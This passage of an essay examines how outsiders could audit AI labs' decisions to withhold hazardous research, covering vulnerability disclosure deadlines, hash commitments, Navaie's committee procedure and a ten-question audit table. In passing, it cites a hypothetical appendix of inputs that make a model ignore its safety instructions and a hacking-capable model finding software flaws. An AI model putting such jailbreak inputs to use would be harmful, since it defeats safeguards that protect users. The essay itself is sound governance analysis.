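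A deadline lets outsiders check whether a promise was kept without understanding the flaw. Project Zero lists the exceptions it has made, 10 in 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) also lists flaws whose details are still secret. One entry records a report to Apple on 30 October 2026 about part of macOS. Its deadline is 28 January 2027, and anyone can check then whether Project Zero has published the details.

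*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead leaves disclosure timelines open-ended by default for flaws OpenAI finds in other companies' software. That gives maintainers more time for a difficult fix, but outsiders have no deadline for judging whether OpenAI is late.

Keeping to a deadline doesn't show that the deadline was sensible. In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter ones, because AI has made it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw independently. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero's limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The limit won't depend on a flaw's severity, since severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*,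 Anthropic aims from January 2027 to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, with several exceptions.

Some software makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while they were still learning to work faster. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Outsiders can check whether Project Zero and Anthropic follow their new rules, but they would need evidence about attacks and repairs to judge which rule is better.

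An outsider has already checked Anthropic in this way. In June 2026 Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined the public list of flaws that Anthropic's models had found. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he counted ten that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. He couldn't say that Anthropic had broken its policy ten times, because the policy allowed extensions and, in his view, contradicted itself about when the details were due.

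Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported in November that Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline. Making many exceptions to a deadline makes overall compliance harder to check, even if each decision is easier to defend. Project Zero largely avoids this problem by making few exceptions and naming them.

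### What a hash can prove

While a flaw is secret, outsiders can't tell whether someone has found it. A cryptographic hash lets the finder prove later that they had. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string, or to work backwards from the string to a long, unpredictable text.

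A researcher can therefore publish the string now and the text in six months. Readers can then run the text through the same function. If the output matches the published string, the researcher had exactly that text when the string appeared.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published hashes of more than a dozen reports and working attacks for flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software. It had found the flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic could describe most of them only in general terms. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

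They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to its maintainer. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August. In July the copy of the post on Anthropic's main website still showed only the hashes, but the deadline had not yet passed for any flaw reported since the post came out.

A matching hash proves that a text existed and hasn't changed, but not that it is true. Carlini and colleagues noted that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". For software flaws, maintainers see the reports and can say publicly whether the flaw was real. According to Anthropic (2026), outside security firms had also confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by 2 November. But of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the same independent check.

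A hash also can't show that the text is complete. If a lab withholds a paper, publishes the hash of a memo giving its reasons, and releases the memo a year later, readers can confirm that nobody has rewritten it. They can't tell whether managers discussed competitors in another memo, or whether the reasons justified secrecy. The lab could even write one memo for withholding and another for publishing, hash both, and later release whichever looked wiser.

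Anthropic's later list of flaws, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November, has a rule that makes this kind of selection easier to notice. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic never removes a hash and marks any entry it withdraws as withdrawn. A lab that gave each decision a number and exactly one hash would have to explain any hash it never opened, though it could still leave a decision off the list.

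Anthropic acknowledges that the "date committed" on its list comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. So to prove that a text existed on a particular day, a reader needs a copy of the list that someone else had saved by then.

Publishing a hash of a short or predictable text can also reveal the text. In its August risk report, Anthropic hid which six of ten security measures had caveats. If it had published a hash of just those six measures' numbers in order, anyone could have hashed all 210 possible combinations and found the match. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until the text is published, prevents this.

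### What carries over to AI research

An AI lab could name its reviewers without revealing anything hazardous, but naming them would achieve less than it did for the bird-flu papers. NSABB was separate from both research teams, and two journals already had the manuscripts when the board recommended redaction, so everyone involved knew the papers existed. If a lab's committee withholds a paper before submission, outsiders may not know there was a decision to question.

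Publishing vote counts would also work well at AI labs. In the invented one-page policy described earlier, the director could send difficult cases to three managers. If the lab reported each year how many of those votes were unanimous, outsiders would learn something about how the committee works. Constant agreement on difficult papers might mean that the managers defer to one of them, while frequent splits would suggest that the criteria are too vague. Reporting yearly totals rather than the vote on each paper would also make it harder for colleagues to tell who voted against a particular paper.

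Disclosure deadlines like those in computer security suit only some AI research. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw usually gives attackers little help, because they still need several other flaws and a lot of work to build a reliable attack. A full description of a faster training method leaves readers much less work. Shevlane and Dafoe also pointed out that many dangers from AI research have no equivalent of a software patch.

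| Withheld research | When secrecy stops being useful | Date the lab could set |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that defeat the safeguards of a model the lab runs itself | When engineers have repaired the weakness | A deadline for publication |
| A faster training method | When other labs have the method | A date to reconsider |
| A method that would help someone build a biological weapon | Perhaps never | A date to reconsider |

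A deadline to reconsider is a weaker promise than a deadline to publish, since the lab can meet it and still keep its secret. But outsiders could check that the lab announced a decision on the promised date. The argument for shorter deadlines in security may also apply to training methods. If AI helps rival labs find the same methods sooner, secrecy delays them less, and the lab should reconsider sooner.

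Even a list of what is being withheld can be hazardous. Project Zero can announce a flaw in a named product because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. An AI lab that announced a way to halve training costs would tell its competitors that such a method exists. The lab would have to be vaguer and list, for example, "one paper on training methods, to be reconsidered in March". Conjecture prefers to hide even the number of secret projects, which would rule out an entry like this.

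A lab can publish withheld research later only if it becomes safe to share. For research that never does, the lab could hash its reasons separately so that it could release them alone. An external reviewer could also read the full text in private and compute its hash to confirm that it was the text the lab had when it made its decision. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the lab was right to withhold it. Reviewers can disagree about this, as they did in the 12-to-6 vote on Fouchier's paper, so it would be better to ask more than one.

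## Procedures proposed to make reviews checkable

An external reviewer can check a lab's past decisions only if someone recorded them. Several researchers have designed reviews that would leave such records, and some of these designs would make part of the records public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the most detailed design, as part of a set of eight principles. The principles would require researchers to publish their code, data and models unless they can document an infohazard. Navaie wanted a fixed procedure for these exceptions because labs could otherwise use them as "a cover for selective opacity".

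### Navaie's procedure

For each restriction it wants to impose, the lab convenes a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert on the subject. If the subject is proprietary, the company's own safety team can replace the outside expert. But if the paper claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, the committee must still include a named outsider. For claims that a company or government will use to justify a decision, Navaie requires a standing body that keeps minutes, like a university review board.

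The committee fills in and signs a form with five parts. For the appendix of forty inputs in the invented paper, the form might look like this:

| Part | What the committee considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale | Any user could make the model ignore its safety instructions |
| Expected harm | How plausible the misuse is and how much damage it would do | Misuse within weeks, with moderate damage |
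| Mitigation | Whether cuts, summaries or controlled access would help | A description without the list would stop most attackers |
| Disclosure level | How much to release, and to whom | Delayed release |
| Re-evaluation | A date or condition for considering a broader release | After the repair, or on 1 March at the latest |

A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction, so the default is to publish. Conjecture and MIRI start from the opposite default.

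There are four disclosure levels. At L0, the lab publishes everything it legally can. At L1, it publishes the work but cuts sensitive details, such as attack instructions, and logs its reason. At L2, it shares the sensitive material with vetted outsiders, who might try to replicate the result or attack the system. At L3, it announces that the material exists, explains why the material is being withheld, and releases it once the risk has fallen.

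Navaie proposes a public log with an entry for each restriction. The entry would give the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld, the reason, who has access, the re-evaluation date and the names of the committee members who signed.

Other researchers can challenge a restriction on the grounds that it is too broad or badly supported, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the re-evaluation date has passed. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must have taken no part in the original decision. Navaie wants the members named so that challengers know who is responsible, and so that members have a reason to think carefully before signing publicly.

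This design mainly prevents over-withholding. The committee meets only when someone proposes a restriction, so an author who sees no danger in the forty inputs can publish them without infohazard review. The threat model also fits misuse better than acceleration.

How strict the committee must be depends on how much people will rely on the paper's claims, which may have little to do with how dangerous its contents are. An exploratory paper might contain a worse hazard than one that supports a product launch, yet a company could restrict or release the exploratory paper without asking anyone outside. None of the four levels lets a lab keep a result's existence secret, even when the main hazard is people knowing that something is possible.

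The procedure is a proposal by one author, Navaie, and nobody is known to have tried it. Navaie used eight well-known alignment papers to test a rubric for scoring papers against the code's eight principles. A second person scored three of them and agreed with the original scores 83% of the time. That is some evidence that different people can apply the rubric consistently, but it doesn't show that a committee would make good decisions about infohazards. Navaie acknowledges that the code is not yet "a validated intervention" and proposes a trial comparing projects that follow it with projects that don't.

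Navaie also expects that few labs would adopt the code on their own, since they would take on burdens that their competitors avoid. One proposed remedy is for conferences to require parts of the code, but they can do this only for papers submitted to them, so a lab could avoid the requirement by withholding the whole paper.

### Does a public log make a decision auditable?

Navaie claims that publishing a restriction's existence and basic rationale is enough to make the decision auditable. Suppose the log entry for the forty inputs lists one appendix of attack inputs, gives "misuse before repair" as the reason, sets a review for 1 March and has three signatures. An outsider can check whether one of the signatories works outside the lab and whether the lab announces a new decision by 1 March. If the published paper marks where material was removed, the outsider can also match that gap to the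 entry.

An outsider can't tell from the log whether the committee judged the danger well. The entry would look the same whether its members spent a week testing the inputs or just signed a form that the lead author had filled in quickly. To tell the difference, someone would have to read the completed form and the inputs, which stay private. The log does show that the lab followed some of the procedure, and it gives an auditor with access a list of cases to examine.

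Random checks would make hollow entries riskier for the lab. Navaie proposes that conferences and funders pick accepted papers at random and check that the promised materials exist. An auditor could similarly pick entries from the log at random and read the forms behind them. If five entries were hollow and each had an independent 10% chance of selection, the auditor would pick at least one of them about 41% of the time. With a 30% chance, that would rise to about 83%. The auditor would still have to recognise a hollow form, and would miss any restriction the lab had never logged.

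A log entry can also reveal part of what the lab is trying to hide. A description such as "training code" reveals little, but the signatures might reveal more. If the outside expert is a well-known virologist, readers will guess that the withheld work concerns viruses. Having the same standing committee sign every entry would avoid this, and fewer outsiders would learn the lab's secrets. However, the committee would know less about some subjects than an expert chosen for each review.

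Conjecture's need-to-know rule, which hides even the number of secret projects, would prohibit a public log. Hiding the number makes some sense for a small company. If it started two secret projects one year and nine the next, competitors might suspect that it had found something important. The same change would reveal much less at a company with hundreds of projects. But Conjecture also gave accountability as a reason for publishing its policy, and outsiders can't hold a company to its rules if they never learn about any of its decisions.

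Navaie and Conjecture disagree partly because they have different kinds of research in mind. Navaie is mainly concerned with safety claims that other people will rely on. These claims are usually public, and readers need to know what evidence is missing. Conjecture is concerned with techniques for building stronger AI, where a competitor may benefit just from learning that a technique exists. A lab that does both kinds of research could log each cut it makes to a published paper, but give only a yearly total for papers it withholds entirely. Outsiders would then lose detail about the withheld papers, where it is most likely to be dangerous.

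### What earlier proposals add

Before Navaie's code, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) had already recommended keeping a record of papers that reviewers reject as too risky, along with each paper's subfield and its authors' institutions. It also suggested recording demographic details to help detect discrimination. At a company, a similar record could show whether reviewers are unusually likely to block papers that criticise its products.

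Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) suggested that authors report any edits their company made to a paper, but left open how to enforce this. Readers would at least learn from such a report that the company had changed the text. Currently, they can't tell unless the company marks its cuts.

It makes six recommendations. Researchers should report the likely consequences of their work and discuss them openly. Managers should review projects earlier and praise staff who identify possible harms. Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and have a separate group decide whether a paper is too risky to publish.

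The separation matters because authors who expect to be punished for listing serious risks will list fewer of them. Partnership on AI therefore warned reviewers not to rely only on the authors' account. It also recognised that a published discussion of possible misuse could give attackers a plan, so it suggested that reviewers read the full discussion and the public get a redacted version.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, proposed a review board inside each lab, with members from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The members would skim each paper and exempt most, leaving perhaps three to ten major decisions for full review. They might have two weeks to make a recommendation, and each lab would decide whether it was binding. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that members might fear retaliation if they opposed a release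 that managers wanted, which is a good reason to include someone the company doesn't employ.

Researchers would also fill in a questionnaire before important releases. In one question, they would suppose that the release had led to a catastrophe and explain what might have happened. In another, they would describe what would follow if every other group released the same kind of work. Wasil and colleagues warned that researchers might complete the form as a formality or use it to justify a decision they had already made. An outsider who saw only the completed questionnaires couldn't rule out either problem.

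The most useful proposal for outsiders is that the lab store a withheld paper in a private repository, with a timestamp and a short statement of why it was withheld. When another team published a similar result, the lab would release the paper and the statement. The lab could also choose to publish after a set time if nobody else had found the result, and researchers could appeal for an earlier release if they thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

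Readers would then have the reasons that the reviewers wrote down before they knew the outcome. If the reviewers predicted in the statement that nobody else would find the method for three years, and a university published it four months later, they had overestimated how much time secrecy would gain. But the released papers would be an unrepresentative sample, because they would mostly be the ones that others rediscovered quickly, while those that stayed secret longest could remain unreleased. The lab would also decide what counted as a similar result, so it could delay a release by interpreting the rule narrowly.

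*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also proposes a way to compare early judgements with later ones. Under the framework, project leaders fill in a form on possible infohazards while they are writing a proposal. If they identify any, they fill in a second form within eight weeks of starting the project, and no later than its midpoint. They complete both forms again when the project ends, and reviewers compare the answers.

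The project leaders score probability and impact on five-point scales. The combined score places the project in one of four groups, from no risk to critical risk, and each group has its own recommendations. Managers and an independent review entity check the assessment. An auditor could then compare two judgements of the same project, each with a date, and notice if a risk had disappeared from the final form without explanation.

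The weak point of the RAND process is its opening question, because a project leader who answers that no infohazard is likely can skip the rest of the first form. The opening question was also the weak point of the author's form in the invented paper's review. The RAND team tested its questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of its own projects, but the paper has not been peer-reviewed. RAND designed the process for biosecurity information, so a lab would have to adapt it before using it for a new training method.

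Schuett and colleagues, who suggested that an AI company's ethics board could handle infohazards, cite a case in which the public learned from outside members' resignations that a company had bypassed its board. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. An infohazard committee made up entirely of employees would be less likely to alert the public in this way.

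### Ten questions for a lab

An outsider can use these proposals, and the evidence from published policies and external reviews, to question a lab about its procedure. The lab could answer all ten questions below without describing any hazardous research.

| Question | A good answer | Evidence that would support it | How a lab could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which research must go through review? | Everything that leaves a team, including code and talks, with a check on authors who see no danger | A list of outputs to compare with the submissions | Count only formal papers as research |
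| 2. Which harms do reviewers consider? | Acceleration and misuse, with commercial reasons recorded separately | The blank review form | Describe a trade secret as a hazard |
| 3. Who decides? | Named people, including at least one the lab doesn't employ | Confirmation from the outside members of how many cases they saw | Choose a friendly outsider, or send that person only easy cases |
| 4. What do reviewers write down before deciding? | The expected harm, the benefits of publishing and the alternatives | Dated forms that an external reviewer has read | Write the reasons afterwards or copy them from another case |
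| 5. What can the lab do besides publish or withhold? | Judge each part of a paper and restrict as little as possible | Yearly counts of edits, delays and private sharing | Offer private access but reject almost every applicant |
| 6. When does the lab reconsider a restriction? | On a date, or after an event, that reviewers choose at the start | The number of overdue reviews and changed decisions | Renew every restriction without rereading the work |
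| 7. Who hears appeals? | People who took no part in the original decision, within a fixed time | The number of appeals and how many succeeded | Discourage appeals, then report that nobody complained |
| 8. What does the lab publish about its decisions? | Yearly totals for each outcome, and a mark wherever it cuts text | Totals that fit the lab's public releases | Leave secret projects out of the totals |
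| 9. Who outside the lab has checked a sample of decisions? | A reviewer who chose cases at random, including papers released in full | The reviewer's own report and terms of access | Choose the sample itself or keep a veto over the report |
| 10. Which decisions does the lab now think were wrong? | Examples of both under-withholding and over-withholding, and what changed afterwards | Dated changes to the policy | Admit only trivial mistakes |

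Labs control most of this evidence. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. It points out that AI companies often control how information about risks is produced and shared, and may have incentives to conceal or distort it. A lab could act on these incentives without lying outright, for example by never asking staff which decisions they regret.

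An outsider should therefore look for answers that someone else can confirm. If a lab reports twelve restrictions and claims that an outside member considered each one, the outside members can add up the cases they remember. If the total is seven, either they have forgotten some or the lab decided at least five without them. The lab's count of public releases allows a similar check, as in the redacted one-page policy. Faking both figures consistently is harder than writing a reassuring description of the process.

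The external reviewer's sample is the most informative of the ten because it tests the judgement as well as the procedure. It is also the most expensive, and it depends on the reviewer's terms. A lab that can't arrange this yet could start by publishing its blank form and its rules for appeals, which would take very little effort.

Adding up the answers to give each lab a score out of ten would be misleading, because a good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a committee of distinguished outsiders can't review a paper that nobody submits to it, and a fixed review date does little good if the same managers always renew the restriction.

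### The questions applied to two labs

The table below applies the questions to Conjecture's 2022 policy and Anthropic's 2023 public statement about its review. "Not disclosed" means the lab may have an answer but hasn't published it. "Absent" means there is good reason to think the feature is missing. Conjecture published almost its whole policy, so a rule that doesn't appear there is probably not part of it. Anthropic published only a short description, so the omission of a rule is little evidence that the rule doesn't exist.

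| Question | Conjecture | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research covered | Disclosed: projects get a secrecy level when they begin | Partly disclosed: all releases, but not who identifies the difficult cases |
| 2. Harms considered | Disclosed: acceleration. Misuse is absent | Partly disclosed: acceleration. Misuse is not disclosed |
| 3. Who decides | Partly disclosed: a named coordinator, with outside approval for publication. The final outside members are not disclosed | Not disclosed |
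| 4. Written reasons | Absent | Not disclosed |
| 5. Options besides publishing or withholding | Disclosed: private sharing and lists of shareable details | Not disclosed |
| 6. Date for reconsidering | Absent | Not disclosed |
| 7. Appeals | Absent | Not disclosed |
| 8. Published totals | Absent | Absent: none found |
| 9. Outside check of a sample | Absent | Not disclosed |
| 10. Record of wrong decisions | Absent | Not disclosed |

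Published totals are the only item for which finding nothing is nearly conclusive for both labs, because outsiders can't use a total they can't find. For the other questions, the two labels call for different responses. For example, an outsider can ask Conjecture to add a right of appeal, but should first ask Anthropic whether it already has one.

Readers can use the table to judge Conjecture's written policy, but it shows almost nothing about the quality of Anthropic's. Conjecture has six "absent" answers and Anthropic has only one, but counting these as failures would rank Anthropic higher mainly because it has published so little. Counting every "not disclosed" as a failure would also be wrong, since Anthropic's formal procedure might satisfy all the questions it hasn't answered.

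If a lab discloses that outsiders take part in its reviews, readers still need to check which decisions they review, because that determines which mistakes they can prevent. Conjecture needs outsiders' approval to publish a secret project, so they can stop a dangerous release but have no say over a project that stays secret for too long. Navaie generally wants an outsider on the committee that decides whether to restrict a project. That outsider can resist unnecessary secrecy but never sees a dangerous paper that nobody proposes to restrict. A lab that wanted protection against both mistakes would need outsiders to review some decisions to publish and some decisions to restrict.
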